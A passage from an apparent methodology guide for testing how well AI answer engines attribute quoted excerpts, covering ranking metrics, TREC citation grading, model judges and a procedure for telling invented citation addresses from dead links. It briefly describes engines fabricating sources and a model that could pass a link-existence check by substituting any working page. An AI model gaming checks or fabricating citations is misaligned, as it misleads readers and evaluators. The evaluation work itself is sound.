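| 1 | Portal reprint | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | *Courier* article | 3 | 7 | 1.58 | 4.42 |
| 3 | Council page | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 7.42 |

The pool holds one original and two copies, so the best possible list has the original first and the copies after it. Its total is 7 + 1.89 + 1.50, or 10.39. Dividing 7.42 by 10.39 gives an nDCG at 3 of 0.71. The reciprocal rank is 0.5 if only the original counts, because it came second.

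The 0.71 describes how good the whole list is compared with the best list the pool allows. The 0.5 describes only how far down the reader has to go to reach the original. The two numbers can put systems in opposite orders:

| First three results | nDCG at 3 | Reciprocal rank of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original, copy, copy | 1.00 | 1 |
| Copy, original, unrelated | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Original, unrelated, unrelated | 0.67 | 1 |
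| Copy, copy, unrelated | 0.47 | 0 |

A system that puts the original first and finds no copies scores lower on nDCG than the baseline, although few readers want a second copy of an article they already have. nDCG at 3 is therefore a poor score for an engine's final answer. An engine that cites only the *Courier* article has followed the prompt exactly but would get 0.67. For answers, a simpler measure is the number of first citations that received each grade. nDCG is more useful for the result lists in an engine's search log, where it shows how much good material the model had to work with.

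Some researchers would go further and give copies no credit. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) describes Bernstein and Zobel's "novelty principle", under which a near-copy of a page the user has already seen counts as irrelevant. The paper gives a good reason for this principle, noting that on one TREC topic, 40 of the 47 relevant documents were near-copies of the same Wikipedia article. But the principle would give no credit to the *Courier* article in the baseline's list, because the reader has just seen the portal's reprint. That is too strict for attribution, since the original gives the reader the right address.

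nDCG also depends on what the pool contains. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) points out that the ideal list rests on an assumption, namely that at least one search engine has found each of the best pages. Before engine 6 cited the sister newspaper's reprint, the *Courier* pool had only one copy, and the baseline's nDCG would have been 0.83. The new reprint lowered it to 0.71 although the baseline's results stayed the same. A tester who adds a ninth engine therefore has to recalculate nDCG for the first eight, even though the grades of their citations don't change.

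The effect of copies may be small over many queries. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) compared scores with and without near-duplicate passages. Including the duplicates raised the share of relevant passages in the top ten but left nDCG at 10 almost unchanged.

When only one page counts, nDCG works like reciprocal rank but penalizes lower ranks less. *An Evaluation of Link Neighborhood Lexical Signatures to Rediscover Missing Web Pages* (2011) used it this way in searches for one lost page. A target in second place scores 0.63 with nDCG and 0.5 with reciprocal rank, and a target in third place scores 0.5 and 0.33.

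### How TREC grades answers with citations

An excerpt test has a narrow question and usually one right page. TREC's retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track grades long answers to broad questions, which is harder. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes 105 queries of two or three sentences each. In one, the user wants to know how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment and training shape athletes. Systems had to answer in at most 400 words and cite passages from a fixed web collection.

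The organisers split each query into subtopics, such as "athlete compensation issues". Assessors graded a passage by how many subtopics it covered:

| Grade | Relevance of the passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated |
| 1 | Related, but only in general terms |
| 2 | Covers one subtopic |
| 3 | Covers two or three subtopics |
| 4 | Covers four or more subtopics |

On this scale, a copy gets the same grade as the original, because both cover the same subtopics. That mattered little in 2025, since the organisers had removed near-duplicates from the collection. But the 2026 track uses a new collection of about 553 million documents, and *CMASS* (2026) reports that 39.6% of them have at least one duplicate.

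The assessors also graded how well each cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Weighted precision averages these scores over citations, and weighted recall averages them over sentences. In an example from Upadhyay and colleagues, the first sentence has a citation that partly supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has none. Precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75, and recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.5. Citations that don't support their sentence lower precision, and missing citations lower recall. To save work, the assessors judged only the first citation in each sentence.

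A system can raise its precision by deleting weak citations. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, had a language model check their system's citations and remove those that didn't support the text. By their own measurements, precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926 while recall stayed at 0.731. Recall didn't fall because a sentence whose only citation is useless already scores zero. In the answers they submitted, 24% of the sentences had no citation.

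Well-supported answers can still leave out essential facts. In the 2025 track, the run with the highest human support score, 0.84, ranked last of 20 in a human assessment of how many essential facts the answers contained. The top run on essential facts had a support score of only 0.36. The best-supported run was called "no-llm-refined", so it may have assembled its answers from copied sentences, which are easy to support.

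Support grading is also useful in an excerpt test, because the page grade alone can miss errors in the sentence that cites the page. If an engine cites the *Courier* article but gives a date that isn't on the page, the page gets a 3, but the sentence is graded as partly supported.

NIST's human assessors graded relevance for 22 of the track's 105 queries, and only for each group's three highest-priority runs. They graded support for 17 queries.

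On the 22 queries, plain BM25 reached an nDCG at 30 of 0.35, while the best run reached 0.69. In their first 100 results, BM25 found 11% of the known relevant passages and the best run found 23%. Other systems can therefore outperform plain search on broad questions, where useful passages are worded in many different ways.

### Model judges

Language models can grade far more pages than people can, but they often disagree with people about individual grades. In the 2025 track, the best model judge gave the same relevance grade as the human assessor only 34% of the time. Its kappa was 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

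Even so, Upadhyay and colleagues found that model judges ranked the runs in much the same order as people did. A judge that scores every run too high can still rank them in the right order. On support, for example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B gave the best run 0.95, while people gave it 0.84. The run with the most essential facts got 0.50 from the model and 0.36 from people.

This is reassuring for TREC, whose main purpose is to rank systems. An excerpt test also has to report how often an engine fails, and a generous judge would make that rate too low. *NormasTCU* (2026) tested model judges on Portuguese-language documents and similarly found them usable for comparing systems by nDCG or reciprocal rank, but not by the share of relevant documents in the top ten.

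Human graders also make mistakes. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human support grades with GPT-4o's. The two agreed on 56% of 6,742 citations. People chose "no support" for 35% of the citations, and GPT-4o did so for 18%. A second person then regraded a sample of 537 disagreements, without favouring either side, and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the first assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had missed a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage, or had apparently relied on what they already knew.

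Assessors' agreement with GPT-4o rose to 72% when they saw its grade before choosing their own. This is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because seeing its grade may have swayed them. An independent check requires hiding the model's grade from assessors.

Language models have particular trouble with middle grades. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models on passages that people had graded. The models graded 19–45% of the passages too highly on a yes-or-no scale and 45–67% on a four-grade scale. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade but often gave it a middle one. Larger models may do better, but *TRUE* (2025) also found that model grades agreed more closely with human grades after some grades were merged.

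Results also depend on which model does the judging. When Irankhah and colleagues had several models grade the same kind of pool, Ministral 3 14B graded 76% of the documents as relevant and GPT-5.5 graded 49% as relevant. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared their system's answers with a standard system's on 20 topics. Their system won 17.5% of the comparisons with one version of GPT-5.6 as judge and 45% with another.

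In an excerpt test, it is therefore better to divide the grading than to ask a model for a grade from 0 to 3. Software can usually check whether the page contains the passage, so the tester only has to ask the model whether the page names the *Courier* as the origin. A person should decide between a 2 and a 3, because identical text gives a model no reliable sign of which page came first.

### Page quality in SourceBench

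A page can be good without being the right source. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded 3,996 pages returned for 100 queries about shopping, factual research, fact-checking, debates and everyday questions. The pages came from eight language models with web search, three AI search tools and the top five results of Google Search. It scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight metrics. The three content metrics (relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality) count one and a half times as much as the other five: freshness, the author's accountability, the owner's transparency, the site's reputation and the clarity of the layout.

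GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100. Google Search came seventh with 79.9, and the AI search tool Tavily came last with 78.3. The pages Google found were slightly more relevant than GPT-5's (3.95 against 3.92), but GPT-5's scored higher on the other seven metrics. So plain search may find pages on the right subject for a broad question without picking the most trustworthy ones.

The order below first place is doubtful, because only five points separate second place from twelfth. The grader was a language model calibrated on 45 pages that two graduate students had graded. On those pages, its average error ranged from 0.37 points for factual accuracy to 0.91 for freshness. Averaging over hundreds of pages evens out random errors but not a consistent preference for certain kinds of page. One of the researchers also works at GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

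Jin and colleagues also checked what share of each system's pages appeared in the first five pages of Google's results. The share was 55% for Tavily and lowest for GPT-5. They conclude that AI search finds good evidence that keyword search buries. But Gemini 3 Pro ranked eighth even though only 21% of its pages appeared in Google's results, so finding different pages from Google isn't enough to find better ones.

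None of SourceBench's eight metrics measures whether a page is the source of a passage. If the portal that reprinted the *Courier* article has a national reputation, its copy would probably outscore the original. SourceBench can describe the pages an engine tends to cite, but it can't replace the attribution scale.

Page quality is also a poor guide to whether a citation supports its claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked 98,020 claims in Google's AI answers against the pages those answers cited. The cited sites had an average credibility score of 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary search results shown alongside the answers, though many sites had no score. Still, the cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims, and this had little to do with how credible the sites were.

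Their labels are more precise than TREC's "no support". The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. An excerpt tester could also separate contradicted claims from unmentioned ones, since a date that the cited page contradicts is a different error from one it doesn't give.

### Recording existence separately

The attribution scale gives engines 7 and 8 the same grade, even though engine 8's URL doesn't lead to a page. SourceBench has a similar weakness, because its lowest relevance score covers both irrelevant pages and technical failures.

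Giving addresses that don't exist a grade of −1 would separate the two engines on this excerpt, but not in the totals. Suppose one engine finds 60 originals out of 100 and cites nonexistent pages for the other 40, for a total of 180 − 40, or 140. Another engine finds 46 originals and one copy and cites real but unrelated pages for the other 53, which also gives a total of 140. The totals don't show that the first engine is much better at finding sources and much worse at admitting failure.

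The tester should therefore record existence in its own column:

| Engine | Cited address | Grade | Page found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Courier* article | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | Portal reprint | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | Magazine article about old valves | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | *Courier* address with a plausible headline | 0 | No |

An engine that declines to name a source has no page to grade, so the tester leaves both cells empty and records an abstention.

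Any page with a grade above 0 must have existed when the assessor graded it, so the extra column matters only for the zeros.

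## Telling an invented source from a wrong or dead one

Engine 8 answered the *Courier* excerpt with an address that leads to an error page. The engine may have made up the address, or the *Courier* may have moved or deleted a real article. The Tow Center's researchers had the same doubt about the 154 error pages among Grok 3's 200 citations. Only a made-up address counts as confabulation, so a tester measuring the rate of invented sources has to separate the two cases.

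### A decision procedure

The tester takes every reply that doesn't fully match the answer key through the same questions. The reply gets the class at the first exit it reaches:

| Step | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the reply name a source? | Go to step 2 | Abstention |
| 2 | Does the address open? | Go to step 4 | Go to step 3 |
| 3 | Does any record show a page at that address? | Dead link | Invented address |
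| 4 | Does the page contain the passage? | Go to step 5 | Go to step 6 |
| 5 | Do the headline, publisher and date match the page? | Correct, or a copy | Right article with an invented detail |
| 6 | Do the headline, publisher and date belong to one real document? | Misattribution | Invented article |

Engine 7 cited a real magazine article about old valves and described it accurately, so its reply stops at step 6 and is classed as a misattribution. If an engine cites the *Courier* article but gives a date that none of its results contained, the reply stops at step 5. If an engine gives the right headline with a made-up address, the reply is classed as "invented address", and the separate headline column records that the engine identified the article.

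The engine's search log is useful at two steps. At step 3, if an address appears in the engine's search results, the engine did not invent it, even if no archive has a copy. At step 5, the engine may have copied a wrong date from a page it retrieved, such as the portal's reprint, and the tester should note copied errors separately. Without a log, the tester can say only that the detail is wrong.

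Steps 5 and 6 catch inventions that an address check would miss. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) examined 9,012 references in survey papers about language models and found 13 that looked fabricated. Nine of these mixed details of a real publication with invented ones. One had the correct identifier for Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, but an invented list of authors and a title that ended "with GPT-4". Anyone who followed the identifier would have found the real paper and might have stopped there. Software that compared author names flagged only two of the nine, so a person should read the details at these steps.

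Some lookups will fail because a server is down or an archive doesn't respond. The tester should record those lookups as "undetermined", since a failed lookup isn't evidence that a page never existed.

### Checking whether an address opens

A web server answers each request with a status code. A 404 ("not found") or 410 ("gone") means that the server has no such page. A 403 ("forbidden") or 429 ("too many requests") often means only that the server blocked an automated request, and a person with a browser may still get the page. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* when they asked AI agents to find articles on a weather pattern. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Anthropic's Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 relevant articles, but allowed access to OpenAI's Codex,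 which found eight.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how misleading such refusals are. They retried 600 cited addresses that had given an ambiguous response, using an automated browser that imitates an ordinary visitor. They found that 89% led to a live page or to a paywall or bot barrier on a working site. The figure was 99.7% for addresses that had returned a 403, but only 52% for those that had failed to connect.

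How a study treats a single website can change a model's result. In one test by Rao and colleagues, 18.2% of the addresses that GPT-5.1 cited were on Reddit, which limits automated checks. After checking some of these by hand, they counted all the Reddit addresses as working and found that 8.5% of GPT-5.1's addresses failed to open. If they had counted all the Reddit addresses as dead, the figure would have been 26.7%.

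In an excerpt test, the tester can send 404s and 410s straight to step 3 and open everything else by hand, trying again on another day if necessary. A bad address can also look like a working one, because some sites respond with their home page or an error message but return a success code. The tester should treat those addresses as not opening.

### How many cited addresses have no archive record

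The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages. Rao and colleagues use it to classify non-resolving addresses, which they define as those that fail to connect or return an error other than 403. They call such an address stale if the Wayback Machine has a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it has none.

They applied these definitions to two sets of answers. The first came from an existing collection of replies to 100 research questions, and they analysed ten of its models and agents. They report that it contains 53,090 web addresses, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger number probably includes other systems in the collection. The second set has 168,021 addresses, which three models cited in answer to 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields.

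In the first set, 5–18% of a system's addresses failed to open, and 3–13% had no archive record. Here are six of the ten systems:

| System | Addresses | Failed to open | No archive record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
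| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

These models are older, so their rates are weak evidence about current products, but the differences between them are still informative. Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of the addresses from deep research systems, which run many searches and write long reports, had no archive record, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search models. But they tested only two deep research systems, and Gemini's supplied almost three quarters of the addresses. OpenAI's had a lower rate than the average search model, so the gap may reflect Gemini's product more than deep research systems in general.

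Four OpenAI search models together gave about 110 addresses that did not resolve, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models wrote addresses without taking them from search results. That seems the most likely explanation, but a batch of failed archive lookups recorded as "no copy" would produce the same result.

For the second set, they report that 8.2% of addresses failed to open, ranging from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology. Journalism was near the low end at 6.0%.

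### Why these rates are not lower bounds

Rao and colleagues' rates of hallucinated addresses can be too high, because they count a real page's address as hallucinated if the page has gone offline and the archive never copied it. They acknowledge this in a footnote, but the same footnote calls the rates conservative lower bounds, meaning that the true rates should be at least as high.

Their other reasons are weak. They point out that they excluded 403s, but almost all of those addresses worked, so this left out very few invented ones. Their main count did include failed connections, and in their own later check about half of those came from working sites. Some errors do make the rate too low. An invented address is missed if the site returns a working page for it, or if the archive once saved an error page there. The rates could therefore be too high or too low.

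Gaps in the archive could inflate the hallucination rates. If the archive has copies of a share *c* of the real pages that have disappeared, then for every *S* stale addresses, the method should wrongly count about *S*(1 − *c*)/*c* vanished real pages as hallucinated. OpenAI deep research had 6.6% stale addresses and 3.5% hallucinated ones. If *c* is 90%, vanished pages account for 0.7 percentage points of the 3.5. If *c* is 65%, they account for all of it. Gemini deep research would still have a rate of about 10.5% at that coverage, and GPT-4.1's rate wouldn't change, because it had no stale addresses. So there is good evidence that some systems invent addresses, but the lowest rates in the table may be mostly due to link rot.

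Archive coverage is a particular problem for news. Lozo (2026) reports in *Fortune* that 241 sites block the Internet Archive's crawler, including those of the *New York Times* and *USA Today*. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) describes the same trend among smaller American publishers, which mostly want to keep AI companies from getting their articles through the archive. The *Guardian* allows the crawler but, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), excludes its articles from the interface programs use to query the archive. An automated check could therefore report a deleted *Guardian* article as invented.

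The best evidence of over-counting comes from a study with search logs. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They applied a similar archive rule, limited to 404s and 410s, and labelled 3,482 cited addresses as hallucinated. But 3,387 of these (97%) had appeared in the products' own search results. A search index can contain a malformed address, but most of the 3,387 were probably real pages that had disappeared. For ChatGPT, the rule gave a higher hallucination rate for addresses from search results (2.0%) than for addresses the model had supplied itself (1.0%). If the rule mainly detected invention, the rate should be higher for the model's own addresses.

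İlter's count of 13 fabrications corrects a much larger figure. The first version of the audit, in January 2026, reported that 17% of the references led nowhere and argued that this was a lower bound. In November, İlter withdrew the claim and put the fabrication rate at 0.14%. The original software had read references from PDF files and often joined an identifier to the text after it, which made the identifier useless. None of the 939 references it flagged as phantoms turned out to be fabricated. No one independently checked the corrected verdicts, but a few mistakes in them would still leave the rate far below 17%.

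An excerpt tester can measure the archive's coverage, because the answer key is a list of real addresses. Suppose the archive has copies of 60% of them, and an engine cites 40 addresses that don't open, 12 with an archived copy and 28 without. If the 12 are 60% of the cited pages that were real but have vanished, there are about 20 such pages, eight of them without a copy. Subtracting those eight from the 28 leaves about 20 invented addresses. The estimate assumes that the archive copied the vanished pages as often as the surviving ones, and it is too rough to classify any single reply.

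The tester has to look further into engine 8's address, because a missing archive copy doesn't show that the engine invented it if the *Courier* blocks the archive. The tester can search the newspaper's site for the headline, check the saved baseline results and look for the address in the engine's log. If the headline appears nowhere and the address isn't in the log, "invented address" is the reasonable label. If there is no log and the site has no search function, "undetermined" is better.

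### Letting models check their own links

An engine could run part of this procedure before it replies. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program, urlhealth, that tests an address and looks it up in the Wayback Machine. They gave three models this tool and 435 of the expert questions, and let the models replace bad citations before answering.

| Model | Non-resolving without the tool | Non-resolving with the tool |
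|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Between 10% and 20% of the addresses the models proposed gave ambiguous responses, so the program couldn't classify them. The program's usefulness also depended on the model's ability to use it. In a trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the model's final addresses still failed.

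The program tests only whether a page exists, so a model can pass by replacing an invented address with any page that opens. In an excerpt test, this would turn an invented address into a misattribution. That would probably be better for readers, but the engine still wouldn't have found the source. A tester should therefore compare all the classes before and after adding such a tool, not just the number of dead links.

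### Asking the same question ten times

The procedure classifies only one reply. Repeating the question in new sessions gives some evidence of why the engine went wrong. If it names the same wrong source every time, a misleading page may be near the top of its search results. If it names a different source each time, it is more likely to be inventing them.

Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number. Farquhar and colleagues, whose narrower definition of confabulation appeared earlier, used it in their 2024 paper to detect confabulations. They ask a model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning, so that two answers belong together if each implies the other. Then they measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

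entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over all groups. Citations are easy to group because two answers belong together if they name the same article.

Suppose engine 7 names the same magazine article in all ten replies. The replies form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is 0. Engine 8 gives six different *Courier* headlines, which appear three, two, two, one, one and one times. Its entropy is 2.45, against a maximum of 3.32 for ten different answers. By this measure, only engine 8's answers look arbitrary.

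The number is easiest to interpret alongside the existence check:

| | Same wrong source each time | Different wrong sources |
|---|---|---|
| The pages exist | A misleading page probably ranks high in the engine's results. | The search results vary, or the engine is choosing among weak matches. |
| No record of the pages | The model may have a stable false memory, or its index may list a page that has gone. | The engine is probably inventing a source each time. |

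A stable false memory is the most serious problem for the method, because the entropy stays low even though the engine has invented the source. Rao and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT for medical references and got five titles that didn't exist. When they asked again, ChatGPT repeated the titles but changed the years and identification numbers. A tester who compared only titles would have found the answers stable, so it helps to calculate the entropy separately for the headline, date and address.

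Inconsistent author names can also reveal an invented source. Rao and colleagues summarise a study by Agrawal and colleagues in which models gave inconsistent author lists for references they had invented but accurate ones for real references. For a news article, the tester could ask for the reporter's name in several new sessions.

Both of those studies used models without web search. Search creates the opposite problem, because an engine's answers can have high entropy even when it has invented nothing. Even two identical Google searches return somewhat different lists, as described in the section on choosing items, so an engine that picks the closest match from each list may name several real articles in ten tries.

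Ten tries are also few, so an engine that names the same source in all ten could still give a different answer up to about 26% of the time. To save effort, the tester can repeat only the excerpts that an engine missed, but the first reply should still decide the score. Some misses will become correct on a second try, and counting those would give the engine extra chances that the baseline didn't have.

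### Real pages that mislead

A citation can lead to a real page and still mislead the reader. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search. They then downloaded the cited pages, which gave them 761,495 citations to check against both the question and the page. They looked for three kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example | Share of citations |
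|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A page that promotes a product, cited for a factual question | 5.1% |
| Suitability | A personal blog, cited for a medical question | 27.1% |
| Fidelity | A claim that the cited page doesn't contain | 30.6% |

Fidelity resembles the support grades in TREC's track on generated answers. It can fail when, for example, a product adds citations after it has formed the answer. Suitability depends on the subject, so a blog that is unsuitable for one subject might be acceptable for a cooking question.

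The models that did well on fidelity often did badly on suitability. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time, but 42.3% of its citations failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku had the lowest fidelity failure rate, 12.3%, but chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time. Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on whether a test measures fidelity or suitability.

Models from the same company tended to have similar results. Seo and colleagues attribute 88–96% of the variation between models to differences between companies, and suspect that a company's search system matters more than its model. With ten models from five companies, chance alone would produce a share of about 44%, so the pattern is probably real. But models from the same company also share much of their training, which could also explain the pattern.

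Readers may not be able to detect the problem from the answer alone. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of those citations failed on fidelity. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of their citations failed.

Seo and colleagues also call their rates lower bounds, which is again only partly convincing. They could download only 58% of the distinct addresses. Forums blocked them most often, and forum pages are more likely to be unsuitable, so the true rate of unsuitable sources may well be higher. This argument doesn't apply to fidelity. Their downloaded copy of a page may also lack text that the search tool saw, and a claim based on that text would look invented. The judge was a language model, GPT-4o mini, though it agreed well with human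 graders on samples of 200 items (kappa 0.79 to 0.88).

Suitability and purpose matter little in an excerpt test, because only one article is the source, but for everyday questions they show how little a working link proves. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that 94–100% of the links in reports by 11 leading commercial models worked, but only 39–77% of the cited claims passed a check against the page. Some of those failures may come from their rule that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it. But that rule can't easily explain why the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% as they raised GPT-5.4's limit on search tool uses from 2 to 150, while more than 92% of the links continued to work.

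## Finding the stage at which the answer went wrong

An answer engine that names the wrong source for the *Courier* excerpt may have skipped the search, received results without the article, ignored the article in the results, or opened it and copied the wrong headline. The tester can use a search log to distinguish some of these failures, but not to learn what the model would have done with better results. To learn that, the tester can run the same excerpts several times, giving the model more help each time.

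### Four conditions on the same excerpts

| Condition | What the model gets | What the change from the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Only the prompt and the excerpt | |
| Own search | The product's normal search tool | What searching adds to the model's memory |
| Frozen results | A saved list of ten results that includes the article | The product's decision to search, its query, its index and its ranking |
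| Page in prompt | The text of the article | Choosing a result, opening it and finding the passage |

Any miss in the last condition happened with the article in front of the model.

Frozen results are one saved list of search results that every model in the test receives. The baseline log already holds this list for each qualified item, but the tester also has to save all ten pages, since a model may open any of them. The software returns the same list whatever the model types, so a poor query doesn't change what the model sees. It should show the list without waiting for the model to search. Otherwise a model that never searches would fail here too, and the tester would mistake a skipped search for a reading problem.

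For the page-in-prompt condition, the tester pastes in the article's text with its headline, publisher, date and web address, but doesn't say that it is the source. A model could get a perfect score by naming whatever page it receives. To catch this, the tester can pair some excerpts with the wrong page, such as the council page about another reservoir, and check that the model doesn't name that page as the source.

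A tester can't replace the search results on a public website, so frozen results and pasted pages require the API. The own-search condition should also run through the API, because the *PaperAsk* comparison suggested that a model can perform differently on a company's website.

Changing one condition at a time can help show where an answer went wrong. In their weather-pattern study, Al Kalbani and colleagues had Codex and Claude Code search for the same 102 articles twice with the same prompt, first without a library login and then after signing in to a university library. With the login, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15, so lack of access explains most of what the agents had missed. The researchers found a different weakness when they gave three tools the PDFs of all 102 articles. The tools correctly picked out the 18 articles that discussed the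 pattern in depth, but they also put 40–79% of the other 84 in that group.

### The running example under all four conditions

Suppose the tester puts the 200 qualified items from the running example through the four conditions:

| Condition | Correct, out of 200 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 20 | |
| Own search | 150 | 130 |
| Frozen results | 180 | 30 |
| Page in prompt | 196 | 16 |

The product misses 50 sources that plain search finds. It loses 30 of these in its own search, 16 when choosing or reading a page from the search results, and 4 after it has read the right page. In those last four cases, the model might name the news agency in the byline as the publisher, or refuse to answer because the article mentions a politician. A company that wants to improve the product should probably start with its search.

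The 20 correct answers without search probably concern older articles in the model's training data, because a model could hardly produce an unseen headline by guessing. If the same 20 are among the 150, search may have contributed nothing to them, so the tester should flag them in the later conditions.

These losses are net differences, and they can hide changes in both directions. Here is one way to get from 150 to 180:

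| | Correct with frozen results | Wrong with frozen results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with own search | 142 | 8 |
| Wrong with own search | 38 | 12 |

In this case, using the frozen results corrected 38 wrong answers and made eight correct answers wrong. For those eight, the product may have found the *Courier*'s page by searching several times, while the frozen list put a reprint first. Alternatively, the model's answers may vary from run to run. Running the own-search condition twice would show how many answers change when the setup stays the same. If about eight change in each direction, that variation is enough to explain the eight new errors, and it probably explains about eight of the 38 corrections too.

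The subtraction also assigns each error to only one stage. If the product's search missed an article that the model would have ignored anyway, the item is still wrong with frozen results, so it counts as a reading failure even though the search failed first. The product's search may therefore have missed more than 30 articles. If the log lists the addresses that each search returned, the tester can count the missed articles directly.

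### Facts that changed after training

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, used all four conditions, though no single model went through all of them. They asked about facts instead of excerpts. Their 225 facts had all changed after the models' training cutoffs:

| Subject | Facts |
|---|---|
| New clauses on US drug labels | 62 |
| Company revenue, share listings and ticker symbols | 52 |
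| Athletes' clubs | 47 |
| Deaths | 43 |
| Changes of senior company officers | 13 |
| Cancer classifications of chemicals | 8 |

Each fact has an outdated value and a current one. An outdated answer therefore suggests that the model relied on its memory or on an old page. In one case, the question was whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, and the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. The model searched once, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes and cited PayPal's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

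That model was GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Walters and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's web search and then with frozen search results, alongside five open models, one of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. For each of the 223 facts that the frozen results covered, every model received the same list of ten Brave Search results, whatever query it wrote, and could open pages from the list. The researchers added the right page to 62 of the lists because Brave hadn't ranked it in the top ten.

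Without search, the models judged 46–58% of claims correctly, which is close to chance. With the frozen menu, they judged 77–94% correctly. They differed far more in how much they read than in accuracy. The share of search episodes in which a model opened no page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. In those episodes, the model relied on snippets, the short extracts a search engine shows under each result.

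| What the model did | Outdated answers | Answers contradicted by a page they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Opening pages probably prevents some errors, but this table may exaggerate the benefit because it pools all the models. The smallest model, qwen3-8b, opened the fewest pages and had the highest rate of contradicted citations, so differences in model ability may explain part of the gap. Errors also depend on the subject. When the open models answered sports questions from snippets alone, 20.2% of their answers were outdated. At least one snippet still gave the athlete's old club for 70% of the sports facts, while no snippet gave the outdated value for the drug labels.

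How often a model opens pages can also depend on the search tool. Luna opened no pages in 9.9% of episodes with the frozen menu, but in 53.6% with OpenAI's own search. OpenAI's tool returned an average of 23 results per search, which may have made the snippets seem sufficient.

The page-in-prompt test covered 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026. Walters and colleagues gave three models a claim that named the old club and counted how often each model accepted it:

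| Condition | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Frozen menu | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Page in prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

The model gemma-4-31b opened no page in any of its 14 failures with the menu, and it made no errors when the researchers supplied the page, so the problem was that it did not open a page when it had the option.

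With no evidence, qwen3-8b accepted only one outdated claim, but with the menu it accepted 16. Perhaps it rejects or declines most claims when it has no evidence, and an old snippet leads it to accept them. More help doesn't always mean fewer errors, so a tester shouldn't assume that scores will rise steadily from one condition to the next, as they do in the running example.

Luna also did worse with the frozen menu, judging 89.6% of claims correctly, compared with 97.5% with its own search. The menu was probably worse than what Luna found for itself, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure how many errors the product's search caused. Luna's own searches returned more results, and the researchers had saved copies of only about four of the ten pages on each menu. Frozen results can reveal errors caused by a product's search only if they are at least as useful as the product's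 own results.

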